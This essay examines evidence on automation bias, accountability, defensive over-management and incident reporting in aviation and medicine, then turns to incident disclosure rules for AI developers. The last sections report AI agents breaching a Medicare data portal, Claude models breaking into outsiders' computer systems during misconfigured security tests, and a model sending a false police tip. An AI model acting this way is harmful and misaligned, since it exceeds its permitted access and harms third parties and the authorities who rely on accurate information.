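Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, measured doctors' decisions as well as their opinions. They gave 372 Danish family doctors six imaginary patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the probability of an infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then saw a test result and did both again. About half the doctors read that the result came from an AI tool, and the others read that it came from a dipstick, a familiar urine test. Both tests were described as detecting 80 per cent of infections and correctly clearing 60 per cent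 of patients without one.

With these figures, a negative result is more informative than a positive one. If 50 of 100 patients are infected, 40 of those 50 will test positive and 10 negative. Of the 50 healthy patients, 20 will test positive and 30 negative. A positive result therefore raises the probability of infection from 50 per cent to 67 per cent (40 out of 60), and a negative one lowers it to 25 per cent (10 out of 40).

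Doctors changed their estimates 41 per cent less when the result came from the AI, and about a third of them effectively ignored it. They gave too little weight to negative AI results in particular, so they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after one than after an equally accurate negative dipstick.

The doctors apparently prescribed more because they didn't believe the AI. Their probability estimates had also stayed too high, and an estimate in a survey carries no legal risk. Doctors who ignored the AI tended to be sceptical of it and concerned that they could not see how it worked. Defensive medicine may also have contributed, since an untreated infection can become dangerous and lead to a complaint, while patients seldom complain about an unnecessary antibiotic. Huang and colleagues did not vary liability, so they can't rule this out, but disbelief alone could explain their results.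 Ignoring the AI for this reason is what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse, and it has the same effect on patients as defensive over-management.

The experiment also suggests that double-checking can increase confidence without adding information. The AI tool had already taken the dipstick result into account, and Huang and colleagues told the doctors so. Doctors who saw a positive result from both were still more likely to prescribe than those who saw only a positive result from the AI.

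### Whether accountability makes people check

People defer to automation a great deal even when nobody threatens them. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flying tasks. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right.

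The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The students followed it 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times. The students relied on the aid this much even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent.

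The students with the aid still did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it. Relying on the aid was mostly sensible, which is partly why the habit is so hard to break. To show that deference is defensive, a study would have to find that people defer more than this when they fear being blamed for disagreeing.

Researchers have mostly asked whether accountability makes people defer to automation less, rather than more. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias in two groups and reported benefits for participants who saw themselves as accountable. Wilkins's (2019) master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, summarises two later experiments, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000)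 and by Shah and Bliss (2017), in which accountable participants made fewer errors of omission and commission.

Wilkins points out that an experimenter was present in the earlier research and acted as an authority figure. People may behave differently on an unsupervised night shift. In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures, all related to scores and sharing resources. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it is unclear whether the promised interview made anyone feel accountable. Wilkins considers the results suggestive but not conclusive.

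Wilkins also cites a review of accountability between people. It found that accountability helped most when participants learned before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, but did not know to whom. Most operators know who will judge them. A controller whose manager dislikes overrides can please him by never overriding, without thinking any harder about the aircraft. Accountability to a known audience may therefore encourage defensive choices more than careful ones, particularly if the manager looks only at outcomes.

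Professional pilots responded less to accountability than the students did. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

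This is weak evidence that a sense of responsibility works where external pressure does not, though it has encouraged that view. Mosier and colleagues looked for the pattern only after the experiment, and a conscientious pilot might both feel accountable and check the instruments, with neither causing the other. The pilots had also spent their careers answering for everything, so one more reminder of their accountability may have made little difference.

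*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested two warnings outside safety-critical work, on people using an AI dashboard to shortlist job applicants. Participants warned that the system could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those warned that they were responsible for the decision did not. People who checked more also tended to choose better applicants.

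A likely explanation is that the warning about errors gave people a reason to doubt the recommendation, while being told that they were responsible did not help them see where to look. These findings may not carry over to safety-critical work, because a sentence about responsibility is much milder than a disciplinary hearing and rejecting a good applicant does not put lives at risk. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, which fits these mixed results.

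### A trial of responsibility rules

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, came closer to the legal question by testing different divisions of responsibility on licensed physicians. The 96 physicians in the analysis each diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. After diagnosing each case, they saw the diagnosis and reasoning of a version of ChatGPT and could change their answer if the two diagnoses differed.

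Liu and Wu randomly assigned the physicians to four groups. One read that the physician was fully responsible, and another that responsibility was shared equally between physicians and the AI's developers. Physicians in the third group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", saw a reminder about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. The control group was given no rule about responsibility. All four groups were about equally accurate before they saw the AI's answer.

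| Responsibility rule | Final diagnoses correct | Calibration score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their performance. This counts against both the view that personal liability makes doctors more careful and the view that it makes their decisions much worse. But with 24 physicians in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from about 9 percentage points worse to 10 points better. The control group may also have assumed that they were fully responsible, as doctors normally are, in which case the other group learned nothing new from the statement.

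The physicians who shared responsibility and those who got reminders agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the other two groups. Yet those who shared responsibility ended up the least accurate of the four groups, and those who got reminders the most accurate. How often people defer to an AI or take over from it is therefore a poor guide to how well they supervise it, because it matters more whether they do so in the right cases.

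The reminder helped physicians get about 1.25 more cases out of ten right than the control group. Liu and Wu think it prompted physicians to verify their answers when it mattered. A plain message to look again might have worked as well without mentioning responsibility, and the trial did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The benefit might also fade in a real hospital, where doctors would see the reminder many times a day and could start to ignore it.

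The calibration scores need particular caution. Liu and Wu define calibration as the absolute difference between a physician's confidence, from 0 to 1, and whether the diagnosis was right (1) or wrong (0). On that definition, the reminder group could average 0.040 only if they were nearly certain of their correct diagnoses and had almost no confidence in the wrong ones they submitted. That is hard to believe of people who were wrong 28 per cent of the time. The score may instead be average overconfidence, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. The accuracy figures don't depend on how calibration was calculated.

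No patient could be harmed in the trial, and nobody could sue. The physicians also knew which rule applied to them. The trial is good evidence that the timing of a reminder can matter, but weak evidence about how doctors behave when they are afraid.

### How well the evidence supports the claim

The claim that fear of legal blame causes over-management is plausible but weakly supported. Operators expect blame, and many would override a system that might be right. But none of these studies varied a real legal threat while holding the danger constant and counting needless interventions. The other explanations, such as overconfidence, distrust of the machine, employers' instructions and fear of injury, each have more direct support.

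Most of the experiments on accountability are also weak tests of over-management because they were designed to detect automation bias. They measured how often people accepted bad advice or failed to check it, so a participant who rejected every recommendation would look like an excellent supervisor. To detect over-management, researchers also have to count how often people reject good advice. Skitka's task included 88 events on which the aid was right, so a similar experiment could easily test whether fear of blame makes people reject good advice more often if half the participants expected a penalty for mistakes.

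The evidence for defensive deference is slightly stronger but still incomplete. Mock jurors have often been more lenient toward doctors who followed an AI's advice, and the doctors in Stroud's interviews worried about contradicting it, so doctors have an incentive to defer and some are aware of it. But Skitka's students followed a faulty aid about two-thirds of the time even though they faced no threat, so some of the deference that people attribute to fear of lawsuits would probably remain without the lawsuits.

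The null results don't refute either claim. Experiments that tell pilots or doctors they are responsible measure the effect of a reminder, not of years in a profession that punishes mistakes. The law may also influence behaviour less than its reputation does. American doctors reported practising defensively at nearly the same rate in the states with the highest and the lowest malpractice risk, which would be surprising if they adjusted their behaviour closely to their legal risk.

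Fear of liability may affect employers more than operators. A company's lawyers might insist that drivers take over whenever they are in doubt, and the drivers would follow that rule without thinking about lawsuits. Researchers who interviewed them would find only that they were following the rule, and an experiment on individuals would detect no effect of liability. Chu and colleagues found that companies gave their drivers opposite instructions about when to take over, so employers evidently have some choice. If a rule is overcautious, the company would need to change it, because protecting drivers from personal blame would not change what they do.

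## Whether punishment reduces incident reporting

After a near miss, an operator can report what happened, including her own part in it, or keep quiet and hope nobody noticed. Marx and Dekker expect fear of punishment to keep her quiet. People who agree with them usually cite one case, which began on a runway in Amsterdam.

### The runway at Schiphol

On the morning of 10 December 1998, the cloud over Schiphol airport was so low that controllers in the tower could not see the runways and had to use radar. A trainee was handling take-offs from one runway, and his coach was also supervising the whole tower. Beside the trainee, an assistant controller was in radio contact with a van leading a towed Boeing 747 that needed to cross that runway.

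The assistant told the trainee that the van was waiting to cross towards a parking area, but it was coming from there. When the trainee later saw a radar target beside the parking area, he concluded that the 747 had finished crossing, although it had barely started. He cleared a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767, with 138 people on board, to take off. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Rejected Takeoff Prevents Runway Collision After System of ATC Defenses Fails* (2001), the Delta crew saw the 747 ahead and abandoned the take-off.

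The tower's equipment had made the mistake easier to make. The trainee controlled the warning lights at the crossing from a new panel with ambiguous labels, and his coach was busy discussing with a colleague which desk should control which lights. The radar picture nearest the assistant did not cover the crossing. After its own investigation, LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control agency, made 23 recommendations, all on matters such as design, staffing and coaching.

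Two years after the incident, prosecutors charged the trainee, the coach and the assistant with providing air traffic control in a dangerous manner. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* gives the fullest account of the court case. In August 2001, a judge acquitted the assistant and sentenced the other two to a fine of about $450 or 20 days in jail. Those two appealed, and the prosecutor appealed the acquittal. In November 2002, a higher court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment. It acknowledged that the tower's facilities had been "less than optimal" and that the prosecution had deeply affected the controllers' lives.

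Other accounts give different numbers, mostly because they confuse the two trials. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service, for example, writes in one passage that two employees were convicted without punishment and in another that three were. The correct number is three, all convicted on appeal, after the first trial had ended in fines for two employees.

### Did reports fall by half?

Soon after the appeal, the journalist Julian Moxon reported that the prosecution had cut controllers' incident reports by 50 per cent. Safety specialists have repeated the figure ever since. CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control agencies, published the yearly numbers in its *Safety Evolution Guide*, which is about LVNL's methods. These numbers cover only occurrences that air traffic control had caused.

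| Year | Reported occurrences caused by air traffic control | Stage of the prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | Charges in December |
| 2001 | 36 | First trial in August |
| 2002 | 26 | Appeal verdict in November |
| 2003 | 27 | |
| 2004 | 45 | |

The largest fall, from 45 to 26, is 42 per cent, so "half" is a slight exaggeration. The numbers are also small, and if incidents occurred independently at a steady average of 36 a year, five yearly counts would vary this much by chance about one time in twenty.

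The drop in reports fits the timing of the charges and the first trial better than that of the final verdict. Reports had already fallen in 2001, and the appeal court did not rule until the last two months of 2002, although LVNL (2024) wrote in a submission on good practice that safety reports "tumbled" after the convictions in 2002. Reports were back to 45 by 2004, two years before Dutch law began protecting people who report, so that law did not cause the recovery.

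The number of reports depends on both how many incidents occur and what share of them people report. If controllers have 50 incidents and report 90 per cent of them, the agency receives 45 reports. That number would fall to about 26 if they reported only 52 per cent, or if they still reported 90 per cent but had only 29 incidents. LVNL changed its tower after the Schiphol incident, so part of the fall in reports could have come from fewer incidents. To find out, someone would need a separate count of incidents, for example from radar recordings.

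Fear is the likelier explanation, judging by what controllers said at the time. LVNL's safety manager, Job Brüggen, later told an aviation symposium hosted by prosecutors that controllers had refused to file reports, saying "I'm not going to write myself a ticket". CANSO adds that they reported only "comfortable" incidents and cooperated less with investigators. These changes may have been a greater loss than the missing reports, and they would not show up in yearly totals.

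### Two airlines that saw no fall

LVNL says its experience is still one of the few reported cases of its kind among air traffic control agencies. One agency's experience, with no comparison group, is weak evidence for a general rule, and the closest thing to a comparison gave a different result.

*What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009), a master's thesis that Dekker supervised, also shows a dip in LVNL's reports in 2001. Houtman asked two Dutch airlines whether their reports had dropped too, since both had been through judicial investigations of their own accidents. One investigation had led to a prosecution, and the other had ended after a judge looked into the case. Both airlines answered that reporting had not fallen after the accident, the start of the prosecution or the sentencing of the pilots. One received fewer reports in 2003 but saw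 no connection with the judicial investigation, and it attributed a later rise to a campaign to encourage reporting. It conceded that there might have been an effect too small to see in its figures.

The airlines' answers are not conclusive either, because each airline was describing its own safety culture and Houtman lacked comparable monthly figures for all three organisations. He suggests that controllers may have reacted more strongly because they meet many colleagues during a shift, whereas a pilot usually works with only one. This is plausible, but he did not investigate it. Flight International quoted a Eurocontrol official who had seen no similar fall across Europe by 2004.

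In Houtman's 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, pilots and controllers mentioned shame, the trouble of filling in a report and fear of punishment, especially by the courts, as reasons for staying silent. But they seldom gave fear of prosecution as their first reason. They tended to report incidents that a recorder would have captured anyway, so an organisation learns least about those that only the operator knows about.

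Houtman, who spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before joining LVNL, considers it "proven" that judicial investigations reduce reporting. His interviews support only the weaker claim that operators see the courts as a threat. Many operators also did not know their legal position. One young pilot told him that she would be completely honest with the police about a crash, and was appalled to learn that they might arrest her for it. A legal risk cannot deter people who don't know about it. LVNL's reports may have fallen, even though the risk was not new, because the well-publicised trial of three colleagues made everyone aware of it at once.

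### A near miss that the machines caught

In April 2013, a Ryanair flight and an Air Portugal flight came too close to each other south-east of Zurich. Pilots repeat a controller's instructions over the radio so the controller can catch any misunderstanding, but this time the controller missed an error. Two automated systems worked as designed, one warning the controller that the aircraft were converging and the other, on board the aircraft, warning the pilots. Nobody was hurt.

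Swiss federal prosecutors nevertheless imposed a fine of 20,000 francs, which the controller contested. A court convicted him, and in 2019 Switzerland's highest court upheld the verdict with a smaller fine and two years' probation (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023, *Just Culture in Switzerland*). Writing in a personal capacity, Brüggen (2019) accepted that the controller had created a danger, but pointed out that such misunderstandings happen hundreds of times a day in aviation. He thought it reasonable to assume that Swiss controllers already reported less, or in less detail, than controllers elsewhere, but he gave no figures.

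Hummel was himself a defendant in another case. In March 2011, two aircraft began taking off on crossing runways at Zurich while he was on duty, and one crew stopped when they saw the danger. According to the magazine Flying, the controller had reported the incident himself. Prosecutors charged him three years later, using the accident investigators' public report. A district court acquitted him in 2016, a higher court found him negligent in 2018, and the highest court cleared him in 2019, mainly because it assessed the danger differently. He did not work in the tower as a fully qualified controller again until the end of 2021. A colleague deciding whether to file a report would probably give more weight to those ten years than to the eventual acquittal.

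These prosecutions matter for automation because they can affect which close calls operators report. An operator who fears prosecution will more readily report a machine's mistake that she caught than a mistake of her own that the machine caught, since reporting her own would incriminate her. Her employer will then underestimate how often the automation prevents accidents, and may give operators more freedom to override it than they should have.

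Automated logs can correct part of this bias, since the warning systems record that the aircraft came too close. They cannot show why the controller missed the error, such as whether he was distracted or overloaded, or whether two pilots spoke at once. Only he can explain that, and a defence lawyer would probably advise him not to.

### How protected reporting works

In 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia. A United Airlines crew had earlier made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

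A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can report it to NASA. NASA's analysts may call her for details. They then remove everything that identifies her, return the part of the form with her name on it, and add the anonymous report to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, they alert whoever can fix it. If the FAA later discovers the violation by other means, she can use the returned part of the form to prove that she reported it. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it waives the penalty.

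The immunity applies only if the pilot filed the report within ten days and the violation was inadvertent. It does not cover accidents or crimes, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose the usual penalty is a 60-day suspension and the FAA has a 30 per cent chance of discovering a violation that the pilot doesn't report. Her average suspension if she stays silent is 18 days. She would therefore stay silent if reporting led to a certain 60-day suspension, but would report if doing so gave her immunity. The FAA's threat is part of the incentive, because a pilot who faced no penalty would gain nothing from immunity. Punishment can therefore increase reporting, provided that people can avoid it by reporting.

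NASA warns against using its Aviation Safety Reporting System database for statistics, since people choose what to report, but it does treat the totals as minimums. Pilots and controllers reported 34,404 cases of aircraft overshooting an assigned altitude from 1988 to 1994, so at least that many occurred. A rise from one year to the next could mean that people made more errors or that they were more willing to report them.

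The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 makes it compulsory to report listed occurrences. Once an operator's organisation receives her report, it has 30 days to send the authorities a preliminary analysis and normally three months to send the final results. National authorities pass the details to a shared European database. Each country must also designate a body to enforce the protections against punishment, to which operators can complain if their employers penalise them.

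The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) shows that the database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, a rise of roughly 45 per cent. However, the regulation had also obliged many organisations to set up reporting systems for the first time, which would have increased the total even if nobody felt safer reporting. Eleven countries had failed to designate a body to enforce the protections. If the protections were responsible for the increase, reporting should have grown more slowly in those countries, but the Commission did not make this comparison. It also noted that in small organisations, colleagues can often work out who wrote an anonymous report.

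The Dutch arrangement deals with criminal prosecution, which the European rules largely leave to national law. It reserves charges in principle for intent or gross negligence, and prosecutors need a judge's permission to obtain material from a company's internal safety investigation. LVNL also tells prosecutors directly about any serious event, so that they don't first hear about it from the press, and later sends them its findings.

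LVNL says the Netherlands has had no prosecutions in commercial aviation for more than ten years. It must mean prosecutions for honest errors, because prosecutors handle other cases in that sector, mostly involving alcohol. The arrangement does not give complete protection, because a court can still order a prosecution and a report can serve as evidence against anyone it mentions except its author.

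Incident reporting in Danish aviation rose sharply after a 2001 law gave people who report immunity and confidentiality. According to the GAIN guide to just culture, Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The rest of the increase was mainly minor events that controllers had not bothered to report before. The same law also made it an offence not to report, so the increase cannot be credited to these protections alone.

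### What more reports are worth

In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that only about 14 per cent of cases of harm to Medicare patients had reached hospitals' own reporting systems. In most of the other cases, staff had not thought the event needed reporting. A law giving staff immunity from punishment would not help with those cases, but a clearer list of what to report might.

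A high number of reported errors can also be a good sign. In the 1990s, the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units and found that the best-led teams had the most errors on record, the opposite of what she expected. Apparently, their nurses were more willing to talk about mistakes. A manager who rewarded units for low error counts would have favored those where nurses were less willing to do so.

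It is harder to show that additional reports make anyone safer. Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues compared English hospitals and found no association between how many incidents staff reported and how many patients died. Reports could still be useful, because a hospital can collect thousands and act on none. LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control agency, analyses about 2,000 reports a year and draws 10 to 15 recommendations from them, which is well over 100 reports for each recommendation. If controllers withheld 20 reports at random, the agency would probably still make the same recommendations. But people who fear punishment hold back the reports that embarrass them most, and those may be the most useful.

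The evidence from European aviation is similarly ambiguous. Accidents fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after Regulation 376/2014 took effect, but the Commission admits that it cannot separate the regulation's effect from that of other work by airlines and authorities. FlightGlobal reported that in an earlier audit for Eurocontrol, air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. The audit relied partly on compliance with safety rules, not only on accidents, but its results suggest that safety can improve for some time without more reports, which people who warn that prosecution will stop all progress rarely acknowledge.

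### When the company stays silent

All these schemes are designed for cases where the person who knows about an incident is an operator who may fear punishment. With autonomous systems, the company often has more information about an incident than any individual does, and it has its own reasons not to report it.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. When Cruise's staff met regulators the next day, they relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud. In some of the meetings, a poor internet connection disrupted the video. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety agency also omitted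 the dragging.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The road safety agency imposed a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise's outside lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. They also found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings.

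The Cruise car had no driver, so an operator's fear of blame cannot explain the omission. A promise of immunity would have helped only if one of those employees had wanted to tell the regulators but was afraid to. Immunity would have been the wrong remedy for Cruise itself, which already had the recording and a legal duty to describe the crash, but also a commercial interest in how the crash looked. A company in that position needs to expect that hiding an incident will hurt it more than disclosing it.

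Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines no-blame investigations with penalties for concealment. It creates inspectors who investigate incidents involving automated vehicles to reduce future risks. They have no role in establishing blame or liability, so an engineer can speak to them about an honest mistake. But the Act also makes it a crime for the company behind a self-driving feature to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, with a more serious offence if someone dies or is seriously injured.

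The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on duties for companies. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The Commission's proposal to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027 would also delay this duty, which depends on them.

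Under the AI Act, an incident is serious only if it led to actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. European aviation law also covers events that could have endangered an aircraft if nobody had corrected them. The Swiss near miss would therefore be reportable in aviation, but if a radiologist caught a dangerous error by diagnostic software in time, the AI Act would not require anyone to report it. Regulators would therefore hear mostly about cases in which human oversight failed.

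Developers of general-purpose AI have recently disclosed many incidents themselves. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Most dated from May or June. In June, one agent breached an Australian portal for Medicare data, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

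Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outsiders' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In a separate case in July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

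Such delays can have different causes. If an engineer noticed the problem at once but kept quiet because she had misconfigured the test, the company needs a just culture. If she told her managers and they waited, the company needs a reporting deadline and a penalty for missing it. If nobody looked at the logs for two months, the company needs better monitoring, and protecting or punishing individuals would not have helped much.

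Officials also have to be careful about what they punish, because a company that has published no cases may have looked less hard or disclosed less than OpenAI. OpenAI's 19 cases are themselves a minimum, like NASA's altitude overshoots. If governments respond to a prompt disclosure as harshly as to a late one, companies will learn to disclose as little as the law allows. A penalty for lateness avoids this. Under the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, a company should send an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. However, the five days begin only when the company finds out, so a developer that rarely checks what its agents have done could report long after the breach and still meet the deadline.
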